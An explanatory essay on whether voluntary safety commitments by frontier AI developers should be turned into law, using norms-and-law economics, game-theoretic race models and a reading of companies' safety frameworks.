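# When Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Should Become Law

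## What AI developers have promised, and what making a promise law changes

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others. Since 2023 they have made public promises to governments about how they will test, secure and report on those models, and most of these promises carry no legal penalty if broken. In July 2023, for example, seven American companies told the White House that they would red-team powerful new models before releasing them, which means that testers, including some from outside the company, would deliberately attack the models to learn what harm the models could do.

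Suppose a developer breaks that promise. A rival is about to release a model, so the developer releases its own, although the outside testers want another six weeks. If the promise is voluntary, the developer pays no fine and the model stays on sale. Reporters may find out, and some customers may leave or some staff resign, or nothing may happen, because nobody has the job of checking. If a statute requires the test, a regulator can ask for the test report, fine a developer that has none and, if the statute gives it the power, keep the model off the market until the testers finish.

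A *norm* is a shared rule of conduct that people enforce without the state. Outside testing, for example, is a norm if frontier developers generally do it and think worse of one that doesn't. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a developer that no law obliges it to make. Norms and commitments often coincide, but a company may follow a norm it never signed, or sign a promise that nobody in the industry treats as a rule. *Defection* means breaking a shared norm or commitment while others keep it, as the developer in a hurry did. A *social sanction* is a penalty imposed by people other than the state, such as customers leaving or staff resigning. *Legal sanctions* include fines, awards of damages and orders to stop. *Hardening* means turning a norm or a voluntary commitment into a legal obligation.

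### The White House commitments of 2023

The promise about outside testing comes first in a list of eight, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives in full. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to:

1. red-team their models, with inside and outside testers, for misuse, societal risks and dangers to national security;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
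3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which let whoever holds them run the model) against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build watermarks or similar tools so that people can tell when a picture or recording came from an AI system;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on which uses are appropriate;
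7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises are of very different kinds. The one on weights describes conduct that an inspector could check, since it limits access to staff whose jobs require it and commits the company to running a programme to detect insider threats. The one on red-teaming at least lists what testers should give significant attention to: whether a model makes weapons easier to build, helps find and exploit holes in software, can control physical equipment, or can copy itself. But companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information, and the eighth promise hardly constrains anyone, since a company that sells frontier systems will want to build useful ones anyway. A legislator who wanted to make the list binding would first have to separate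 the promises and consider each one individually.

The July commitments are narrower in scope than their headings suggest. Where one refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights this explicit focus on frontier models. Eight more companies joined in September, bringing the total to fifteen, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. So a July signatory could release a model weaker than GPT-4 without having promised to red-team it. A September signatory had promised to red-team any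 major release that was more powerful than its own previous best, even if it was much weaker than the leading models.

O'Brien and Miller, reporting the July announcement, noted that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described the promises as only a first step toward binding obligations. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that its drafters knew voluntary pledges alone would not be enough, and that President Biden issued an executive order for this reason. President Trump later overrode the order.

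### Seoul and the companies' own safety frameworks

The next round of commitments came at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

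A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Some companies had one before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Most frameworks make safeguards depend on a model's capabilities. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give someone with little training real help toward a biological weapon. It explains which test results would show that a model has the capability or is close to it. Then it lists the safeguards it will have in place before going further, such as tighter security for the weights or filters on what the model will answer.

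In Seoul the companies agreed on what such a policy should contain. Each signatory sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it will stay below them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard would bring the risk below the threshold. This is the strongest promise in these documents, because it could require a developer to abandon an entire product.

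The Seoul commitment also involves two promises, which can fail separately. A company promises governments that it will publish a framework, and in that framework it tells the public what it will do. The company chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results. It could therefore technically keep its promise to governments by publishing a framework with thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. The Seoul text also allows a company to issue a laxer framework later.

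### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on, in the summary of Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers, each of which checks the one before:

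- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, with controls that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the chance that a model hacks into systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
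- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems in them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Banks and public companies have long had similar arrangements, as a commentary in the National Law Review points out, because management should not be the only judge of whether its controls work.

Under the accord, an outside auditor checks whether a developer's controls are operating "as intended", which means as the developer designed them. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls are operating as intended. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains more generally that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety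 Pledge Mocked*, objects that the accord neither defines "alignment" or "robust internal controls" nor provides a way to measure them. The National Law Review adds that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, no standard of independence and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. The 2023 list went further on publication, as its signatories promised public reports that included the safety evaluations they had run.

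The pact's wording has drawn as much comment as its content. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a federal body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. He observes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, he writes, because nobody could ever show that a company had breached it. The pact uses "will" only where the companies agree to hold meetings.

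That reading is a little too harsh, and it seems fair to count the accord as a commitment. According to the long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord ends by declaring that the companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. A Cato Institute commentary goes further and calls the industry's responsibilities explicit and clear. Martin's worry about breach still applies, because "this" refers to a set of controls that each company designs for itself.

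It is unclear whether the accord also places outside experts inside the companies. Sanger says it does, and that it goes beyond the 2023 pledge in this respect. The clause that The Western Journal quotes mentions only an independent auditor or evaluator, not one permanently based at a company. Sam Altman of OpenAI did commit to embedded evaluators, but according to Nautilus he did so in a post on X replying to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about two weeks before.

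Trump called the accord "morally binding". The sentence that matters most for the future of these promises comes near its end: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In 2023 the signatories treated regulation as something that was coming and would replace their promises, but three years later the signatories, including the President, treat it as a possibility.

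### What a law would add

If Congress took up the suggestion and enacted the accord word for word, very little would change. A court could do little with a statute under which companies "should" have "robust" controls, and no agency would be responsible for checking whether they did. Voluntary commitments lack the features that give a law its effect, so a legislature has to add them when it turns a promise into law.

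A law can reach developers that never signed. The Cato Institute commentary, though friendly to the accord, raises the possibility that a new frontier company would decline to follow a standard it had no part in. Courts might eventually treat the accord as industry custom and hold everyone to it, but that would require slow litigation. Established companies can be missing too. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first seven signatories in 2023, but neither is among the six companies of 2026. A statute applies to every developer that fits its definition and falls within the state's jurisdiction, which still leaves out some developers abroad.

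When a commitment becomes law, the state also sets the penalty, and a developer can read the maximum fine in advance. When a developer breaks a voluntary commitment, its customers, employees and critics decide separately whether to respond, so it can only guess at the total penalty. The Cato Institute commentary notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might already act against a company that fails to live up to a public commitment. But such a case would rest on the company having misled people, so a developer that had promised nothing, or had openly withdrawn its promise before breaking it, would have a good defence.

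Making a commitment law can also make it easier to check whether a developer is keeping it. A regulator with the right powers can demand test results, inspect records and punish a company for lying about them. Under a voluntary commitment, the developer decides how much to disclose, and outsiders may not know enough to tell whether it has broken its commitment. The law can address this problem even when the government negotiates terms with one company at a time, as CFIUS does. By statute, the agreements CFIUS makes to reduce a security risk must be effective and verifiable, and the government must be able to monitor and enforce them, according to Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

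Finally, once a promise becomes law, a developer can no longer revise it alone. A company that finds a threshold in its own safety framework inconvenient can publish a new version with a higher one. If the threshold is in a statute or regulation, the company has to persuade a legislature or agency to change it, in public and usually against opposition. A legislature can leave developers some of this freedom by requiring only that each follow its own framework. One drawback of legislating is that bad rules also become harder to fix.

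Law also limits what the government can do. The Cato Institute commentary complains that it is unclear what the government may do to a company that breaks the accord, including whether a good audit protects the company from legal action and whether officials could use export controls to shut it out of markets. It argues that this uncertainty gives the executive wide latitude to punish companies without having to give much justification. A statute could list the permitted sanctions and the grounds for them, and that alone might lead a developer to prefer some laws to some promises.

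Whether a voluntary promise by frontier AI developers should become a legal duty depends on how far the harm from one developer breaking it exceeds any gain, whether social sanctions are enough to deter that, and whether law would work better without unacceptable drawbacks.

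## The test: when law should back a social norm

Lawyers and economists who study social norms usually treat law as a supplement to those norms. If people behave well without a law, passing one adds costs and changes nothing. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, therefore hold that law becomes relevant only when neither self-interest nor social norms give people an adequate incentive. In their view, law matters mainly to the "bad man" described in 1897 by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who doesn't care about his neighbours' ethical rules but very much wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. A developer whose customers insist on outside testing, or whose engineers would be ashamed to skip it, will have its models tested even if no statute requires it.

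Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, argues that law should supplement norms where they fail to control harmful behaviour. He calls his version of this approach the "normative failures" theory of law, by analogy with the theory that governments should regulate where markets fail. This leaves open what counts as failure, and how bad it has to be before a law would do more good than harm.

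### What norms do well and badly

In *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, Shavell (2001) compares the threat of legal sanctions with moral incentives: guilt and disapproval for bad acts, virtuous feelings and praise for good ones. He considers how large and likely the sanctions are, what information each system needs, what each costs to run, and how well each works on firms and on people with no moral sense.

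Guilt works even when nobody catches the offender, because an engineer who skips a safety test knows that she skipped it. Other people have to find out before they can disapprove, but they can act on much weaker evidence than a court. Cooter notes that citizens use everything they hear, including gossip and rumour, whereas officials have to hold a hearing and follow rules of evidence. Posner and Rasmusen (1999) argue in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* that norms do particularly well compared with law when single violations are too trivial, or too hard to prove, to justify the expense of trials, police and prisons. Their example of a rule unsuited to law is the one against poor table manners. Among the promises developers made in 2023, the one to prioritise research on societal risks would be a good candidate for leaving to norms. A court could spend months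 deciding whether a company had given research on bias enough priority, while the company's own researchers probably have a fair idea already.

Norms mostly lack force. Cooter observes that many people will complain about someone smoking in an airport, but few will step in to stop an armed robbery, because heavy punishment is risky for whoever imposes it. It can also be expensive. The state pays its inspectors out of taxes, but a bank that drops a developer's model over a broken promise pays for the switch itself, and everyone else shares the benefit. Posner and Rasmusen list six kinds of sanction that support norms, from guilt to ostracism, and add that many people are impervious to the informal ones. A fine still matters to people who feel no guilt or shame, have no reputation to lose, or have so few valuable dealings with others that ostracism doesn't hurt them.

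A start-up with no customers yet may be in that position. Firms in general are an awkward case because only the people who run them can feel guilty. Several executives usually share the decision to release a model, and each can feel less guilty because the others agreed.

Shavell concludes that morality suffices where the private gain from bad conduct and the expected harm are both modest, and that law should supplement it where both are large. When only the gain is large, people may well break the norm, but society loses little and may even come out ahead. When only the harm is large, a mild social sanction deters everyone except people who do not respond to social sanctions at all. The case for law is strongest when a developer could earn hundreds of millions of dollars by skipping a test that might have prevented a disaster.

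### The test as two inequalities

Shavell's conclusion can take the form of two inequalities. One describes the developer's choice. It defects if

gain from defecting > expected social sanction + expected legal sanction

An expected sanction is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that someone imposes it. Where no law applies, the last term is zero. The other inequality describes the legislature's choice. A law is worth having if

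unoffset loss that the law prevents > cost of the law

The downsides of a law include the regulator's salaries, paperwork for developers that would have kept the promise anyway, and the loss of any useful conduct that a clumsy rule stops. A law prevents a loss only if it changes what somebody does, so defections that social sanctions would have deterred, or that continue despite the law, don't count toward its benefits.

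The *unoffset loss* from a defection is the harm it does minus the gains it brings to the defector and to everyone else. The defector's own gain counts because breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. For example, a developer might be right to release a model before outside testing ends if the testers want six more weeks to repeat tests the model has already passed, and the model would help hospitals fix a software flaw that criminals are exploiting now. Posner and Rasmusen warn that people will refrain from efficient actions if a sanction is too severe. They say even parents do best to instil guilt mild enough to let their children make worthwhile exceptions.

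Only real gains count, though, and money that moves from one company to another is not a real gain. If a developer releases a model early and takes $150m of profit from a rival, it is richer and the rival is poorer by the same amount. The $150m belongs in the developer's inequality, because it tempts the developer, but it drops out of the legislature's, because society as a whole has gained nothing. (Customers who switch may get a model they like better, and that does count, as a gain to users.)

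Social sanctions require the same care, because they may destroy value or only transfer it. Cooter imagines a defendant whose negligence costs a victim $100, and whose customers then boycott him, which costs him $25. If the customers move to his competitors, who gain $25, the boycott has only transferred value, and the total loss is still $100. If nobody gains what he loses, the total loss is $125.

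### The test with numbers

In the earlier example of a developer that wants to release a model before its outside testers have finished, suppose that skipping the rest of the test is worth $200m to the developer. All the numbers here are invented. If the public finds out, customers and staff will leave, which will cost the developer $300m, but it puts the chance of being found out at 30%. The expected social sanction is 0.3 × $300m = $90m. Without a law, the developer skips the rest of the test because the $200m gain is larger than the $90m expected loss.

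Suppose skipping it creates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100bn, so the expected harm is $1bn. The developer gains $200m, and users gain $100m from having the model six weeks sooner. Assume for now that all of the developer's gain is new value. The unoffset loss is then $1bn − $200m − $100m = $700m.

To get the developer to run the test, a law has to add more than $110m to the expected sanction. If a regulator would catch and fine the developer half the time, the fine must exceed $220m. A maximum fine of $20m would add only $10m to the expected sanction, so the developer would still skip the test, and the public would pay for a regulator and get nothing in return. With a large enough fine, the law prevents a $700m loss in each such case. If the law costs $150m a year and one case comes up every year, it is worth having.

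A fine of just over $220m is the least that will stop this developer. Another developer, with $500m at stake, would still skip the test. Cooter's rule for damages suggests a different way to set the fine. Under this rule, the injurer pays for the harm it causes to others, minus any value that the social sanction has already transferred to others. Here the net harm to others is $1bn less the $100m that users gain, or $900m. If the departing customers and staff all go to rivals, who gain what the developer loses, the social sanction transfers $90m on average, which leaves $810m. At a 50% chance of punishment, that means a fine of $1.62bn. A developer would then skip the test only if it stood to gain more than $900m, in which case the gains would exceed the harm.

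If $150m of the developer's $200m gain is a transfer from a rival's profits, the developer is just as tempted, but the unoffset loss rises to $850m. For a company in a race, much of the gain from an early release is probably such a transfer.

The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is also the hardest number to estimate. At 0.3%, the expected harm is $300m, equal to the gains, so stopping the developer would achieve nothing on balance. At 0.45%, the law would just cover its cost. Two legislators who agree on every other number could therefore vote in opposite ways because one thinks a disaster is three times as likely as the other does.

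Suppose a developer has promised to publish a report on its new model's weaknesses. Skipping the report saves it $5m and carries a 20% chance of a backlash that would cost it $10m. The expected social sanction is therefore only $2m, so the developer breaks its promise. Some customers then use the model for work it cannot do and lose $8m in total. Subtracting the developer's $5m saving leaves an unoffset loss of $3m. If six developers each do this once a year, the annual loss is $18m, and a law that costs $25m a year to run is not worth having, even though the norm has failed and the failure does real harm. With nine violations a year, the loss would be $27m and the law would be worthwhile. Posner and Rasmusen note that violations may be trivial individually but not in aggregate.

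### What government can do besides punish

The developer in the first example might have run its test without the threat of a fine if it had put the chance of exposure at 70% instead of 30%. The expected social sanction would then have been $210m, more than the developer stood to gain. A statute that only required developers to disclose which tests they had run could therefore achieve the same result as a $220m fine at a lower cost, provided that developers told the truth and customers cared.

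Posner and Rasmusen describe several ways government can shape norms. Shame and shunning work only if people hear of the violation, and false information can lead them to punish the innocent, so the law offers remedies for defamation. Government can also strengthen private enforcement, as courts do when they uphold an arbitrator's award. Where people mainly need to coordinate, it can announce a new rule, as Sweden's government did when it switched traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. Government can also fight bad norms such as duelling. Posner and Rasmusen suggest barring duellists from public office, since an ordinary penalty may only make a duel better proof of honour.

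Yet Posner and Rasmusen are wary of government intervention in norms because its effects are hard to predict. In one of their models, some workers are steady and others wild, and employers cannot tell them apart. Marriage does nothing for a worker's output, but only steady workers find it attractive, so employers pay married workers more. If the government subsidises marriage, wild workers marry too, employers lose a useful signal, and productivity falls. Compulsory testing might have a similar drawback. While outside testing is voluntary, a bank choosing between AI models can infer something from a developer's willingness to pay for it. Once testing is compulsory, the bank can learn only from the results, if it sees them. Posner and Rasmusen think that government may often do best not to intervene. When it does, they expect it to be less intrusive if it supplements norms than if it replaces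 them.

The strength of a social sanction also depends on how many people keep the norm. Cooter suggests that as fewer people smoke in airports, non-smokers may become more aggressive toward those who still do. In his illustrative model, the tipping point is 20%. If fewer people than that follow the norm, the share falls to zero, and if more do, it rises to 50% and stays there. A legal sanction lowers the tipping point to about 15% and raises the stable level to about 65%. A law therefore brings a modest improvement where many people already keep the norm, and makes a large jump more likely where nobody does.

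Norms can also collapse after one member breaks them. Established American law firms at first refused to organise hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. According to Cooter, almost all of them began to do so after one firm did. If one developer skipping a test would lead others to skip theirs, the $700m in the example is too low, because it leaves out the harm from those other skipped tests.

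Cooter's model also explains how a law can work without official enforcement. After Berkeley, California, required owners to clean up after their dogs, the pavements became much cleaner, though officials never issued a citation. Residents had become more willing to complain, and owners knew it. The example is a poor guide to AI testing, because anyone on the street can see dog mess but almost nobody outside a company can see that it has skipped a test.

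### Whether the norm is a good one

All of this assumes that the norm is worth keeping. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, gives a reason to expect that many norms are. He proposes that people in a close-knit group tend to develop norms for ordinary problems that maximise the group's wealth. A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to keep the others in line. A norm maximises wealth if it minimises the sum of the cost of making and policing agreements and the loss from worthwhile exchanges that never happen.

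His evidence comes from whalers, mostly between 1750 and 1870, who often had to decide who owned a whale that one crew had struck and another had caught. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and mild, and a whale belonged to a crew as long as a line held it to their boat. This rule was easy to apply and usually rewarded the crew that had landed the first harpoon, which was the hardest part of the hunt. Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder, so the line was more likely to break or have to be cut to save the boat. American crews hunting them tended to give the whale to the first ship to fix a harpoon in it, as long as that ship stayed in fresh pursuit. This rule left more to argue about, but it kept crews willing to strike first. Whalers did not let one ship pull a whale off another's line in any fishery, since that would have rewarded crews for waiting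 while others did the work. American whalers settled their disputes this way for more than a century without help from American courts.

Like the whalers, frontier developers are few and meet one another repeatedly. But they cannot easily see whether a rival has finished its tests, whereas a whaling crew could see another ship's harpoon in a whale. Without that information, developers may not be a close-knit group by Ellickson's definition.

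Members of close-knit groups can also stop cooperating. Ellickson found five reported American cases about the ownership of whales at sea, and nearly all concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, as the industry was starting to decline. In two of the cases, both sides came from the same port. One explanation he offers is that captains who expected few more voyages had less reason to cooperate. By the same reasoning, a developer that expected its next model to decide the race permanently would have less reason to cooperate.

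Even where Ellickson's hypothesis holds, it concerns only the wealth of the group's own members. The whalers' rules helped them kill whales efficiently but did not stop them from depleting one fishery after another. To set sound quotas, they would have needed to understand how whales breed and to monitor catches worldwide. Ellickson concedes that a trade association or a legal system would probably do this better than informal norms. He adds that New Englanders may not have wanted quotas anyway if they feared that newcomers from other ports would take the whales they left. He concludes that norms that enrich a group's members may reduce outsiders' wealth by more than the members gain. *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of his later book on norms, mentions a milder case in which professors photocopy one another's articles in violation of copyright. The professors benefit, and the publishers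 bear any loss.

This limit matters for AI safety because nearly everyone a disaster would hurt is outside the group. Ellickson's hypothesis gives some reason to expect good norms on matters that mainly affect developers, such as warning one another about thieves trying to steal model weights. It gives no reason to expect a strict enough norm on outside testing, since developers pay for the tests and the public gets most of the benefit. A norm might also be too strict. Established developers could agree on a test that prevents little harm but costs more than a new competitor can afford.

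Eric Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, doubts that norms reliably serve even the members of a close-knit group. He blames gaps in what members know, strategic behaviour, and moral traditions. A norm emerges as many people react, more or less unconsciously, to one another's conduct, so nobody is in charge of correcting it. Legislators, by contrast, are few, interact often, and have committees to analyse information. He therefore argues that legislatures and courts produce more efficient rules than groups do, under a variety of plausible conditions.

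Posner also describes a weakness of legislatures. Public-choice economists, who assume that politicians pursue re-election, expect statutes to favour concentrated interest groups, because such groups gain more from a law than they spend lobbying for it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. A few AI developers with billions of dollars at stake are such a group, so a statute based on a lax norm may be lax for the same reason the norm was.

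Posner's account weakens the case for simply copying the developers' promises into law. His definition of a norm excludes rules that private institutions draft and issue, so it excludes the White House and Seoul commitments, which officials and executives negotiated over months. In the dozen reported British and American cases over contested whales, judges always deferred to a whaling custom once a party had proved it. But those customs had lasted for decades among people who bore most of the consequences themselves. A legislature has much less reason to defer to a text that the regulated companies helped write and have hardly tried out.

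Cooter argues that the state should align law with the norms that help people cooperate. In related work, Cooter reasons that officials are too remote from most citizens to reward good character, whereas families, friends and colleagues can. That favours legislating where engineers already look down on a colleague who cuts corners, because people inside the company will then support the statute. But a norm that engineers support may not be good for everyone else, so a legislature also has to check whether breaking it causes an unoffset loss, counting outsiders' gains and losses along with the industry's. If a testing standard serves only to keep out competitors, breaking it causes no unoffset loss, and the state has no reason to punish anyone for it. Enforcing a safety framework whose thresholds can't be reached would prevent nothing, so the legislature would have to write a stricter rule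 of its own.

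## How much a developer gains by breaking a shared commitment

The developer in the earlier example stood to gain a hypothetical $200m by skipping the last six weeks of outside testing. A real developer could not work out its own gain without guessing what its rivals were doing. An early release is worth a lot if every competitor is still waiting for its testers, but it may only keep the developer level with its competitors if they have all stopped waiting.

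### Two games

Suppose two developers have each promised to finish outside testing. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of an accident. A developer that keeps its promise while the other breaks it gets 0. The table shows one developer's payoffs for two guesses about what a developer gets if it alone breaks the promise.

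| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Break it, if a lone defector gets 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Break it, if a lone defector gets 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a lone defector gets 4, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets 1 more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, whatever its rival does, so both break it and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it. Proof that the rival is keeping its promise doesn't help, because a developer can still get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own. A penalty larger than 1 for breaking the promise would make keeping it the better choice, whether the penalty came from the state or from customers and staff.

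If a lone defector gets only 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. With these payoffs, a developer does best by keeping its promise if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and by breaking it if it thinks the chance is lower. No fine is necessary, and inspectors whom both companies believe might be enough to keep them to their promises.

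Developers make this choice repeatedly, which can give them a reason to keep a promise even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each would respond to a broken promise by breaking its own from then on. Breaking a promise would then gain a developer 1 in the current round and lose it 2 in every later one, so it should keep the promise if the later rounds together count for at least half as much as the present one. But the threat works only if the rival finds out and there are later rounds.

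### A model of the race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two teams racing to dominate a market with an AI system. In each round, a team develops either safely, at a small cost and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no extra cost and a higher speed, *s*. The teams share a small income each round in proportion to their speeds, and the winner takes a much larger prize, which the teams split if they finish together. A team that developed unsafely has a probability *r* of losing everything it has earned in a disaster.

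Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if

r > 1 − 1/s

But teams settle on safe development without any outside push only if

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second condition is harder to meet because of how teams choose. In the model, 100 teams meet in pairs and tend to copy the behavior that has earned the most, and a safe team that meets an unsafe one earns almost nothing. Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone, where teams would be better off acting safely but learn to act unsafely.

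In their main runs unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, which puts the thresholds at 33% and 78%. Their formulas then give these average payoffs per round for one team, rounded to whole numbers:

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 1 |
| 50% | 51 | 39 | 76 | 1 |
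| 70% | 51 | 23 | 46 | 1 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 1 |

At a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so the teams themselves have no reason to want a safety rule. At 50%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team gains by developing unsafely whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. At 70%, it is a stag hunt, in which developing safely is a team's best choice if the other team does the same. A team should then develop safely only if it is about 80% sure that the other will. At 90%, it needs to be only about 17% sure.

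The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of disaster from unsafe development reaches about two-thirds. Hardly any developer can believe that skipping a test is that dangerous, so on these assumptions real developers are probably not in a stag hunt. The shortcut does not have to save much time, either. If unsafe development were only 5% faster, a 10% chance of disaster would still produce a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 96 for a lone unsafe team, 51 each for two safe teams and 49 each for two unsafe ones. Defecting is so tempting because the winner takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. If a developer that finished a month behind could still earn nearly as much as the winner, most of the gain from defecting would disappear. Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends a good deal on whether the market is winner-take-all, as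 the model assumes.

### Punishing broken promises instead of all risk-taking

Han and colleagues then add punishment, which slows the offender down. The punisher is either a rival, which also loses some speed, or an outside institution. If punishment slows offenders a lot, slows the punisher little, and falls on every team that takes risks, it works well in the dilemma zone. But it also makes teams act safely when the chance of disaster is only 20%, which lowers each team's payoff from 62 to 51. The paper calls this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only dangerous shortcuts, but early in the life of a technology nobody knows which shortcuts are dangerous.

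The proposed alternative lets teams choose whether to promise. Before a race, each of the two teams can promise to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both do. A team can be punished for promising and then cheating, but not for taking risks after refusing to promise.

The table shows why this does better. At a 20% chance of disaster, teams that openly refuse to promise earn 62 each, so others copy them and nobody is punished for useful risk-taking. At 50%, two teams that promise and keep their word earn 51 each. A team that refuses gets 39, because the others hold back only for partners who have also promised. Promising and then cheating would earn 76, but the punishment removes that temptation by cutting the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team. Where punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

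Despite the paper's title, only joining is voluntary, and developers that join must keep their promise. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce this. With this approach, a legislature could punish developers that break safety promises without requiring anyone to make one.

Several of the model's assumptions make that course look better than it is. Most importantly, the model assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, and it counts only the racers' earnings as "social welfare". In the earlier example, skipping a test created a 1% chance of a $100bn loss, nearly all of it to outsiders. A 1% risk would fall well within the range where risk-taking is the better choice under the model, even though the expected harm to outsiders far exceeded the gains. Once outsiders can be hurt, the freedom to stay out of an agreement lets a developer keep exposing them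 to that harm.

The learning process also handles rare disasters poorly. Teams copy whoever has done well, but if a shortcut leads to disaster one time in a hundred, nearly every team that takes it will have done well. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, and they may run the decisive race only once, so they may have little to copy. Punishment also requires someone to see that a team cheated, which is often the hardest part in AI development. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates of what AI companies earn.

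Han and colleagues compare AI developers with companies racing to develop a vaccine. A vaccine company can't collect its prize until the authorities approve the product, so it has to show that it followed the safety procedures. An AI developer can usually release its model without such approval. The comparison suggests a stronger law, one that makes release conditional on a completed test. Skipping the test would then gain the developer nothing, and the size of the fine would matter much less.

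### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In the model, the teams that do well in the dilemma zone act safely only with partners who have also promised to do so. Two leading developers have written a similar condition into their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with such a capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change only if

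- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause when it appeared. The clause's conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, and the duty to announce the change gives others a chance to object. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen. The last condition also ties the minimum level of safeguards to that of the least careful rival. If one developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, every developer with such a clause could reduce its own to slightly above that level, provided it met the other conditions.

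Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pausing if it could not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaces this with plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The company says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

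An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors once it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, again delaying if necessary. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the case that matters most in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this wording leaves the decision with Anthropic.

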